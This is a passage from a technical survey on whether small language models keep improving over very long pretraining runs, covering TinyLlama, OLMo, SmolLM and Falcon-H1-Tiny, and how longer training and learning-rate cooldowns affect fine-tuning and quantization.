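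After the release, a Hugging Face user suggested in *Phenomenon of saturation not reached?* that the team continue training until the model saturated. Continuing cleanly would have been hard because the cosine schedule had already lowered the learning rate to its minimum.

### The effect of the falling learning rate

TinyLlama's published average score rose by 2.8 points between 1 and 3 trillion tokens. The formula and the curve from Gadre and colleagues together predict a gain of about 0.9 points from the extra tokens. That prediction is rough because it comes from different text and a different set of tasks, but the gap suggests that other changes also raised the scores. The repairs to the data and the drop in the learning rate from 77% of its peak to 10% probably both helped.

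The project's chat models give a rough estimate of the learning rate's effect. The team fine-tuned several mid-run checkpoints on a collection of conversations. TinyLlama reported large improvements, which it attributed to the lower learning rate in fine-tuning and to the model becoming better at using what it already knew. The table shows the HellaSwag scores.

| Tokens | Base checkpoint | After fine-tuning |
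|---|---|---|
| 503 billion | 49.56 | 53.81 |
| 1 trillion | 52.54 | 56.81 |
| 1.5 trillion | 53.68 | 58.59 |
| 3 trillion | 59.20 | |

After brief fine-tuning, the 1.5-trillion checkpoint scored within a point of the finished base model, which had trained on twice as many tokens. The last doubling of tokens added 0.6 points if the whole fine-tuning gain came from the lower learning rate, and 5.5 points if none of it did. The true figure probably lies between the two, but the published scores aren't enough to narrow the range. By contrast, the fine-tuned scores rose by 3 points between 503 billion and 1 trillion tokens, so TinyLlama may have been levelling off on this task.

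The learning rate schedule also complicates comparisons with other models. At 503 billion tokens, TinyLlama's average benchmark score was 48.28, almost the same as the 48.30 of Pythia-1B, which trained on only 300 billion. But Pythia-1B had finished its schedule, while TinyLlama's learning rate was still at 94% of its peak.

Results on harder tests varied by task. On MMLU, a four-choice test, TinyLlama scored between 24.7% and 26.5% at every checkpoint, about what guessing would give. The scores stayed flat because it never started to do well on the test in this format, not because it had learned all it could. Its score on DROP, a reading test, rose from 11.4 at the first checkpoint to 15.5 at 2.5 trillion tokens and stayed there. On HumanEval, the number of programming problems it solved rose from 9 to 15 out of 164.

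### No published held-out loss curve

A validation loss curve would have been the most useful result for studying saturation, especially because the model saw the same text more than once during training. The training script calculated validation loss every 5,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and sent it to an online log. But the paper by Zhang and colleagues doesn't include a validation loss curve for either version of the model. Its only loss plot shows the training loss of version 1.1.

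The logged values would also be hard to interpret. Each measurement used 100 batches of eight sequences on each graphics card, or about 1.6 million tokens, while McLeish and colleagues used 100 million for Gemstones. The validation text came only from SlimPajama, so the loss did not reflect performance on code, which made up 30% of the training text. Repairing the loader and rebuilding the data also changed the loss partway through the run. One user asked in the bug tracker why the validation perplexity had dropped so much after the data-loading fix.

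The evidence on whether TinyLlama overfitted is indirect. TinyLlama had about 860 unique training tokens per parameter, while the models that overfitted in the experiments on repeated text had about one or fewer. Overfitting was therefore unlikely after three passes over its data.

### Version 1.1

The team then fixed the known faults and trained a new model, TinyLlama v1.1, from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. It had three stages:

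- 1.5 trillion tokens of SlimPajama, without the StarCoder data
- 350 billion tokens of either more SlimPajama or a specialised mixture
- 150 billion tokens with a batch four times larger, which served as a cooldown because the learning rate was already low

| Test | v1.0, 3 trillion tokens | v1.1, 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 59.20 | 61.47 |
| ARC Challenge | 30.12 | 32.68 |
| BoolQ | 57.83 | 55.99 |
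| Average of seven tasks | 52.99 | 53.63 |
| HumanEval | 9.15 | 6.71 |
| Average of four harder tests | 19.87 | 19.44 |

Version 1.1 did better on all seven tasks in the first group except BoolQ. The gain was more than four standard errors on HellaSwag but only a little over one in the average score. Zhang and colleagues call the improvement marginal. On the harder tests, the new model was slightly worse on average, mainly because it solved fewer programming problems after training without the StarCoder data.

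It would be wrong to conclude that the third trillion tokens were useless or harmful. The two runs differ in the following ways as well as in length:

| | v1.0 | v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | SlimPajama and StarCoder | SlimPajama only |
| Known faults | schedule and data loading | fixed |
| Cosine schedule | 3 trillion tokens | 2 trillion tokens |
| Batch at the end | about 2 million tokens | 7.2 million tokens |

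By the formula, training on a third trillion tokens would lower the loss by about 0.009, which would raise the average score by roughly 0.3 points. Any one of these changes could have a larger effect. To isolate the effect of the token count, the team would have had to train the v1.1 recipe twice, once for 2 trillion tokens and once for 3 trillion, with a full schedule for each. At the speed the project reported, the 2-trillion-token run alone would take about 60 days on 16 graphics cards.

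The specialised variants give better evidence of whether the model could still learn. Both started from the same checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens, or about 1,400 tokens per parameter. After the last two stages on a mixture with more code and mathematics, one variant solved 25 of the 164 HumanEval problems, compared with 11 for the general model. The Chinese variant raised the average score on four Chinese tests from 47.5 to 58.4. A model of this size could therefore still gain new skills quickly when its training text changed. The code variant also lost about 3 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, so it may have lost other abilities in exchange for some of the gain.

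### Other long runs

The table compares TinyLlama with other models whose makers have released checkpoints or described how training went. The ratios for Llama 2, Llama 3 and SmolLM3 are repeated from earlier.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Evidence about the end of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 | training loss still falling |
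| TinyLlama v1.0 | 1.1 billion | 3 trillion | 2,700 | scores rising to 2.5 trillion tokens, then level within noise |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | Meta's statement that performance was still improving |
| OLMo-1B | 1.2 billion | 3 trillion | 2,500 | better base scores at 3 trillion tokens than at 2.3 trillion |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | 3,700 | public checkpoints |
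| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 11 trillion | 6,500 | mixture adjusted between stages |
| Falcon-H1-Tiny | 90 million | 800 billion | 8,900 | good final scores despite repeated text |

Llama 2's training run used a cosine schedule, so part of the late decline in its training loss comes from the falling learning rate. When Meta announced Llama 3 in April 2024, it said that its 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models had both kept improving log-linearly up to 15 trillion tokens, meaning that each doubling of the tokens brought the same gain. Under the Chinchilla formula, each doubling lowers the loss by about 22% less than the doubling before. Both can hold for a while, because benchmark scores flatten more slowly than the loss. But Meta published no intermediate scores with the announcement, so outsiders couldn't check how closely the gains followed a log-linear trend.

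The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints from the OLMo-1B run. The base model was better at 3 trillion tokens than at 2.3 trillion, but researchers have since used these checkpoints to show that the ranking can reverse after fine-tuning.

SmolLM3's checkpoints are also public. The Tucano 2 team chose its Portuguese benchmarks partly because scores on them rose steadily, so that rise is weak evidence about SmolLM3. SmolLM2's results are even harder to interpret. Hugging Face says it focused on better data and longer training than for the first SmolLM models, so the gains between generations combine the effects of both. The team also adjusted the data mixture at each stage based on the previous stage's results, so a benchmark score that rose late in the run may have done so because the developers added text that helped with it.

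### Falcon-H1-Tiny and repeated high-quality text

The Falcon-H1-Tiny models from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi have the highest ratio in the table. TII also used them to test an idea about when repetition is safe. High-quality text is scarce, so a developer who never repeats it has to fill most of a long run with ordinary web text. TII found that a model gradually forgets specific tokens it saw long ago, and called the number of tokens this takes the memorization window. It proposed that developers can repeat a source without limit if each pass through it spans more training tokens than the window.

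Suppose a source has S tokens and makes up a fraction f of the mixture. The model processes S/f tokens of the mixture in each pass through the source. If the window is W tokens, the largest safe fraction is

f = S / W

TII estimated a cautious window of 500 billion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model and scaled it in proportion to model size. The window would be about 5 billion tokens for a 100-million-parameter model, so a source of 5 billion tokens could fill the whole mixture. For a 100-billion-parameter model, it would be about 7 trillion tokens, and the same source could fill less than 0.1% of the mixture.

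By the same scaling, TinyLlama's window would be about 80 billion tokens, and one full pass through its data was about 12 times longer. The earlier experiments on repeated text also fit this idea. The 146-million-parameter model that overfitted after 59 passes had only 100 million unique tokens, far fewer than the roughly 10 billion in its estimated window.

TII trained a 90-million-parameter model from the start on a mixture with 25% instruction data, such as questions with good answers. It compared this model with one trained on general text first and instruction data afterwards. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the model trained on the mixture scored 50.1% and the other scored 40.8%. TII describes the result as implicit confirmation that repetition is safe, but says the idea still needs systematic study.

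The comparison shows that the mixture matters, but not whether the models were still learning at 800 billion tokens, because both trained for similar lengths. In a similar comparison of reasoning models, TII used the best checkpoint from each run. This is a sensible way to choose a model to release, but it hides any later decline.

Falcon-H1-Tiny could help test the explanations for Pythia's decline. The main model has a width of 512, the same as Pythia-70M, whose loss was lowest at about 1,500 tokens per parameter. Falcon-H1-Tiny was trained on about six times as many tokens per parameter. Its good final scores suggest that the long training did not severely harm the model, but only the loss at successive checkpoints could show whether it had passed its best point. It is also not a close match for Pythia, because it combines attention with Mamba, a different method of carrying information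 forward through a text.

### Why a single run is weak evidence

These runs can disprove general claims, such as that every model with about a billion parameters collapses after 1,000 tokens per parameter. TinyLlama's scores would have shown such a collapse. The runs are much less useful for estimating how much the last trillion tokens contributed, because the data and the schedule changed too.

The choice of training data can matter more than the token count. Li, Fung and Huang (2024) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a carefully chosen part of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and report strong performance with far fewer tokens than TinyLlama used. Even small parts of a mixture can have unexpected effects. TinyLlama v1.0 scored 53.4 on the Chinese tests and the general version of v1.1 scored 47.5, although neither run aimed to teach Chinese. Zhang and colleagues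 found that about 4% of the code data was Chinese text, and v1.1 had dropped that data, so v1.0's higher score can't simply be attributed to its extra trillion tokens.

The learning rate schedule also affects the result when the model, data and token count stay the same. *Deciding the optimal lr schedule (which is cosine)*, a public experiment report, describes runs of a 500-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens. Every run with a peak learning rate of 0.008 did significantly better than the one with 0.0008. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* found that the shape of the cooldown alone can make a substantial difference. If a long run levels off, a developer who has tried only one schedule can't tell whether the model or the schedule is the cause.

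Published runs are also a selected sample. Hugging Face restarted its SmolLM3 run after 1 trillion tokens, and says that reports on finished models "only show what worked". A company that sees a model get worse will usually fix the training recipe and start again, or release an earlier checkpoint, so most released models would show no sign of late degradation even if it were fairly common. The Pythia suite is an exception because EleutherAI published the checkpoints of the models that got worse.

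## Fine-tuning and compressing models that were trained for longer

Most of the results so far describe base models, which only continue a text. Before release, developers usually fine-tune a base model to follow instructions, and many also round its weights to fewer bits so that it fits on a phone. Since 2024, researchers have found cases in which a longer-trained model loses more performance in these steps than it gained from the extra training.

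### OLMo-1B after instruction tuning

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested checkpoints from three open training runs. They coined the term "catastrophic overtraining" for cases where pretraining a model beyond a certain number of tokens makes it perform worse after its weights are later changed.

| Model | Tokens at the tested checkpoints | Tokens per parameter at the last one |
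|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 40 billion to 3.1 trillion | about 2,600 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 80 billion to 3.9 trillion | about 550 |
| Amber-7B | 120 billion to 1.3 trillion | about 190 |

The team fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, using either Anthropic-HH, which has 180,000 instructions with responses, or 200,000 examples sampled from the TULU mixture. They also attached a vision model to each checkpoint and trained the combined system to follow instructions about images. They tried several learning rates for each checkpoint and kept the one that did best on the target task. For instruction tuning, that task was AlpacaEval, in which a larger model judges whether an answer is better than one from a reference model. They also measured general ability on standard benchmarks.

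OLMo-1B's scores before fine-tuning rose with each checkpoint. But after tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on ARC than the one at 2.3 trillion, and no better than the one at 1.5 trillion. The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,100 per parameter. After image tuning, scores on image tasks kept rising with more pretraining, but the score on PIQA, a test of physical reasoning, fell.

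OLMo-2-7B did not show the effect up to 3 trillion tokens. By then it had trained on about a fifth as many tokens per parameter as OLMo-1B had when its decline began, so this result can't show whether larger models are immune or would decline later.

The differences for OLMo-1B are small. On ARC Challenge, a 2-point drop is about 1.4 standard errors. The team averaged three fine-tuning runs, which reduces the randomness of fine-tuning but not the error from the limited number of questions. Several scores fell together, which is stronger evidence than a drop on one benchmark. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, also fine-tuned seven OLMo-1B checkpoints in the ordinary way and found the same downward trend.

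Both groups used checkpoints from a single pretraining run, and in another run the trend might reverse at a different point or not at all. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on artificial geometry questions, changing only the random seed. The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but after fine-tuning, accuracy on a harder kind of question ranged from 7% to 50%. Changing the fine-tuning seed had a much smaller effect. Their task is far simpler than language, so the effect may not be the same size in language models.

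By the corrected Chinchilla formula, training OLMo-1B from 2.35 trillion tokens to the end of its run at 3.09 trillion lowers the loss by only about 0.006. Even a slight increase in the damage from fine-tuning can cancel that gain.

### Longer training and sensitivity to change

Springer and colleagues point out that public checkpoints from one run differ in learning rate as well as token count. To remove this difference, they trained models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters, excluding embeddings. They trained each size on six amounts of C4 web text, from 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, and gave each run its own cosine schedule that reduced the learning rate to zero. The longest run of the 30-million-parameter model reached about 4,300 tokens per parameter.

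Their simplest test added random noise to the finished weights:

θ′ = θ + ε, where ε is drawn from N(0, γ²Σ)

Here θ is the list of weights, Σ holds the variances the weights had before training, and γ sets the strength of the noise. Models of the same size therefore received equally strong noise, but it raised the perplexity on C4 more in those that had trained for longer, a trend the team calls progressive sensitivity. As training got longer, the perplexity after noise first fell and then rose, because the added damage eventually outgrew the gain from more training. With stronger noise, the rise began earlier in training.

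At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning also damaged the longer-trained models more, although it moved the weights about the same distance whatever the length of pretraining. Since a developer would choose the learning rate separately for each model, the team also did this, searching over more than 20 rates. The table shows which measures eventually got worse with more pretraining for the 30-million-parameter models, even at each model's best rate.

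| Fine-tuning task | Perplexity on general web text | Perplexity on the task itself |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | got worse | did not |
| StarCoder (Python code) | got worse | did not |
| MR (film reviews) | got worse | did not |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | got worse | got worse |
| TREC (types of question) | did not | got worse |
| SIQA (social situations) | did not | did not |

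Springer and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to how the best fine-tuning learning rate changes with longer training. If a longer-trained model does best with a much smaller rate, the smaller steps make up for its greater sensitivity. If the best rate falls slowly, the model keeps improving on the new task but forgets more of what it knew. If the best rate does not fall, the model gets worse at both the new task and what it knew before.

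Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured sensitivity in another way. They made two copies of a network, slightly changed the weights of one, trained both on identical batches and measured how far apart they ended up. Pretrained networks were far more stable than new ones, but more pretraining sometimes made a language model less stable.

### A mathematical model of the trade-off

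Springer and colleagues also proved that the effect can arise in a much simpler system, a network of two matrices that learns a linear map. Such a network learns the features of its task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the squared error by σ². But it also gives later noise something to disturb, which adds an expected error of 2dγ²σ, where d is the width of the network. The net change in the error after noise is therefore about

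(2dγ² − σ) × σ

The change in error is negative when σ is greater than 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.5, so a feature of strength 2 lowers the error by 3 and one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Because the network learns strong features first, training lowers the error early on and raises it later.

A similar calculation applies to fine-tuning on a second task that uses the same features with different strengths. Fine-tuning moves a learned feature from its old strength, σ_pre, towards its new one, σ_ft, which adds at most (σ_ft − σ_pre)² to the error on the original task. Learning the feature during pretraining had lowered that error by σ_pre². If σ_ft is more than twice σ_pre, the network ends up worse at its original task than if it had never learned the feature. The proof shows that when the tasks differ enough, and nothing limits how far the weights move, longer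 pretraining must eventually make the fine-tuned network worse at its original task. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delays this decline, but the network then learns the second task less well.

The proof shows that the effect needs no overfitting and no fault in the training process, but it gives little indication of when the effect appears in a real model. Unlike a real language model, the linear network cannot learn new features during fine-tuning, so training it for less time protects it by leaving some features unlearned. The linear network also has no learning-rate schedule, and later work suggests that the schedule is a large part of the cause.

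### Token count or the falling learning rate

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining, and not the token count alone, makes models fragile. Their argument depends on sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upward when the weights move. For small changes, the increase in pretraining loss is approximately

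½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in that direction)

In a sharper model, the same fine-tuning step therefore destroys more of what the model learned in pretraining.

In plain gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that limit because steps in a sharper region overshoot. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth of its peak therefore raises the limit tenfold. This has not been proved for large language models, which are trained with other optimizers and see each text only once.

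Calculating the sharpness of a model with billions of parameters takes too much computation, so Rofin and colleagues instead added tiny random noise to the weights and measured how much the model's predictions on 4,000 text samples changed. In Pythia-14M, which is small enough for the exact calculation, the two measures closely tracked each other.

They applied the test to checkpoints of five models. Sharpness rose during pretraining in all of them, but two runs help separate the possible causes. The open models SmolLM3 and Apertus-8B kept a constant learning rate for most of their training and lowered it only at the end. Their sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply when the rate fell. They then fine-tuned SmolLM3's checkpoints on Anthropic-HH for 500 steps each. The loss of accuracy on general benchmarks and the change in the model's internal representations both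 jumped at the same point in pretraining.

If the number of tokens alone caused the fragility, the fragility should have grown over the trillions of tokens that SmolLM3 was trained on at a constant learning rate. The OLMo-1B results can't show whether the token count or the learning rate was responsible, because the learning rate fell as the token count grew.

Rofin and colleagues say that this evidence is only correlational. To test their explanation directly, they trained a SmolLM3 checkpoint for another 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the last 1,000 steps. Sharpness did not rise in either run, contrary to their prediction. They suspect that the test was too short or that a change of training text disturbed it. The 2,000 steps covered about 4 billion tokens, less than 0.04% of SmolLM3's full run, so the result is weak evidence against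 their explanation. However, the explanation still lacks a successful direct test in a large model.

The small models trained by Springer and colleagues were more sensitive after longer runs, even though every run ended at a learning rate of zero. This seems to be evidence against the learning-rate explanation, but a cosine schedule stretches with the run. The 128-billion-token runs spent 32 times as many steps at low learning rates as the 4-billion-token runs, which gave sharpness more time to grow. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the length of this phase for a 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens. Lowering the rate over the last 20% of the run gave the best base model, but lowering it over the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best results after fine-tuning on code. A cleaner test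 of the two explanations would train one model at a constant learning rate, branch off from several checkpoints, lower the rate over the same number of steps in each branch, and fine-tune all the resulting models.

Sharpness is probably only part of the mechanism. Springer and colleagues compared the curvature formula with the measured loss in three of their models. The formula was accurate for very small weight changes, but for changes as large as those in fine-tuning, the measured loss rose well above the prediction.

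### Changing the end of pretraining

If the cooldown is to blame, a developer could skip it. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They compared a constant learning rate with six schedules that lowered it, then fine-tuned every model on the Tülu 3 instruction mixture, with a separate search for the best fine-tuning rate. The table compares the constant-rate model with the best of the six on each measure.

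| Measure | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss before fine-tuning (lower is better) | 0.071 higher | 0.127 higher |
| Benchmark average before fine-tuning | 1.7 points lower | 0.8 points lower |
| Average of three tests after fine-tuning | 0.3 points higher | 1.1 points higher |

Before fine-tuning, the constant-rate models had a clear disadvantage of 0.071 in loss, which by the corrected Chinchilla formula is more than a model could gain from any amount of further training after 2 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning erased the difference. It is less certain that the constant rate is better, because two of the three tests after fine-tuning have only about 800 questions each. The standard error of the average is about 0.8 points, larger than the gain for the smaller model. Yano and colleagues report the same pattern after 2 trillion tokens of training.

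The differences were larger with mid-training, a phase on higher-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning. Models that kept a constant learning rate through both phases finished 4.5 and 5.2 points ahead of models that followed a cosine schedule and then lowered the rate further. Part of this gap is not due to fragility, because the models with the falling rate were already behind after mid-training. Their rate was probably too low for them to learn much from the new text.

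These results complicate the use of cooldown forks to decide when to stop a run. A fork gives the best estimate of the base model's loss, but the trunk checkpoint it came from may be the better starting point for fine-tuning. For this reason, Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, ask developers to publish the weights and optimizer state from before the cooldown.

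Watts and colleagues kept the cooldown but tried to limit the sharpness directly. Their main method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), looks for weights whose loss stays low after a small disturbance. At each step, it moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the update there, and applies it to the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation per step.

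The team pretrained models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens, with SAM or with AdamW, the standard optimizer. They then fine-tuned the models on five datasets at many learning rates and compared runs that had learned the new task equally well. In the 60-million-parameter model, at 3,200 tokens per parameter, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after pretraining with AdamW and by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM. SAM's advantage grew with the number of pretraining tokens, although its base models were no better than AdamW's and sometimes worse. Raising AdamW's peak learning rate also reduced forgetting, but it too made the base model somewhat worse.

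Watts and colleagues compared SAM and AdamW models with the same pretraining loss to check whether SAM helped only by training more slowly, so that its models resembled shorter AdamW runs. The SAM models still forgot less. On three of the five datasets, the AdamW models became more fragile once their pretraining loss fell to about 3.43, while the SAM models continued to improve.

Developers can apply SAM late in a run. OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, was trained on another 50 billion with either SAM or the standard recipe. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the SAM version lost 31% less of its score on general benchmarks than the standard version. The extra training added about 1% to the original run. This is the most practical result among the changes to pretraining, though it comes from one model.

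Weight decay is another possible remedy. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) argues that it improves plasticity, the ability of a trained model to learn something new. But a more plastic model does not necessarily forget less. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as already too plastic, because they learn new material quickly but also lose the old quickly. A developer who tries stronger weight decay therefore has reason to measure general benchmarks as well as the target task.

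### Changing how fine-tuning starts

Most developers start with a finished base model and can change only the fine-tuning. The simplest change is a smaller learning rate. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) at a range of constant learning rates, and compared the runs once each had reached the same loss on the instruction data. The runs with higher rates scored lower on six general benchmarks. Lin and colleagues had also found in 2026 that smaller fine-tuning rates preserve more of a model's general ability.

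Rofin and colleagues explain the difference by measuring the effect of a single update. Doubling the step size roughly doubles the change in the model's internal representations but less than doubles the improvement on the new task, so many small steps reach the same loss with less change to the representations than a few large ones. A sharper base model behaves as if the learning rate were higher, which is why longer-trained checkpoints degrade more at the same rate.

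This comparison measured the models' loss on the instruction data they had trained on, not their performance on new instructions. The team says it therefore can't recommend how to balance forgetting against success on the new task. It advises using the smallest learning rate that doesn't hurt success on that task. In the controlled runs by Springer and colleagues, the smallest learning rates postponed the decline but left the models worse at the new task.

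Another approach is replay, which mixes ordinary pretraining text into fine-tuning. Developers mainly use it to prevent forgetting, but Kotha and Liang found that it can also improve the new skill. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on 4 billion tokens in total, with only 4 million tokens from the target domain. They measured the benefit by how much more target text ordinary fine-tuning would have needed to do equally well:

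- 1.87 times as much for instruction following
- 1.49 times as much for mathematics
- 1.09 times as much for code

Replay also raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by up to 4.5% on web navigation and by 2% on questions in Basque. The small model in the controlled experiment had trained on only about 27 tokens per parameter, so that experiment shows that replay is useful in general but does not test it on an overtrained model.

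Patil and colleagues did test it on one. They fine-tuned the seven OLMo-1B checkpoints, from 1.38 trillion to 3.09 trillion tokens, with three methods. Ordinary fine-tuning switches at once from web text to instructions. Constant replay gives both kinds of text equal weight throughout. Their own method, loss smoothing, moves gradually from one to the other:

loss = (1 − α) × loss on pretraining text + α × loss on instructions

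where α rises from 0 to 1 over the first 16, 64 or 128 updates. The fine-tuning runs lasted 141 updates on Anthropic-HH and 483 on TULU. With three learning rates and three seeds for each combination, the study comprised 630 runs.

After ordinary fine-tuning, scores fell as pretraining got longer, as in the earlier study. With smoothing, they held steady or rose, and the best single result on TULU came from the final checkpoint, the one pretrained longest of the seven. Constant replay also reduced the decline. Whether a checkpoint looks overtrained can therefore depend on how fine-tuning begins, so a decline after one recipe does not prove that the last part of pretraining was wasted. The methods require pretraining text or a close substitute. Patil and colleagues drew theirs from OLMo's published data, but developers fine-tuning a model whose training data is unpublished would have to guess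 at the mixture.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 1 billion parameters takes up about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about half a gigabyte at 4 bits. At 4 bits, the weights in each group can take only 16 values. Rounding each weight to the nearest of these values acts much like the random noise that Springer and colleagues added.

The curvature formula suggests why a longer-trained model can lose more from rounding. Rounding moves the weights by a distance that depends mainly on the number of bits, and the damage grows with the model's sharpness. With evenly spaced values, removing one bit doubles the gap between them, which quadruples the squared distance and the predicted rise in loss. The formula probably underestimates the damage at very low precision, as it did for large changes in fine-tuning. A developer can offset sensitivity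 in fine-tuning by taking smaller steps, but the only equivalent for simple rounding is to keep more bits.

Small differences in the damage from rounding matter late in a long run. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, doubling a run of 2 trillion tokens lowers the loss by only 0.015. If rounding raises the longer-trained model's loss by 0.015 more than the shorter-trained model's, the extra tokens do not improve the compressed model.

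Kumar and colleagues found in 2024 that, with enough training text, further pretraining can make a model worse after quantization. They fitted scaling formulas to more than 465 pretraining runs and found that the damage from quantizing a finished model grows with the amount of text it has trained on. Their largest models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on at most 26 billion tokens, about 15 per parameter, so applying the result to a model of that size trained on trillions of tokens is an extrapolation.

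The learning rate may matter here too. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found in October 2025 that quantization error increases as the pretraining learning rate falls, which Rofin and colleagues cite in support of their own explanation. The experiment with OLMo-2-1B is also consistent with it. When Watts and colleagues reduced the model to 4 bits per weight, the version that had finished its training with SAM lost 40% less on general benchmarks than the version trained with the standard recipe. Both versions had trained on the same number of tokens, so the way a run ends can considerably change how much performance a model loses when compressed.

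Very small models may face a further conflict between performance before and after compression. In the sweep by Kulkarni and colleagues, the 4-million-parameter models did best with weak weight decay, but this also lowered their effective rank, and lower effective rank was associated with more damage from compression. A developer who plans to release only the compressed version should therefore choose between checkpoints after rounding their weights.
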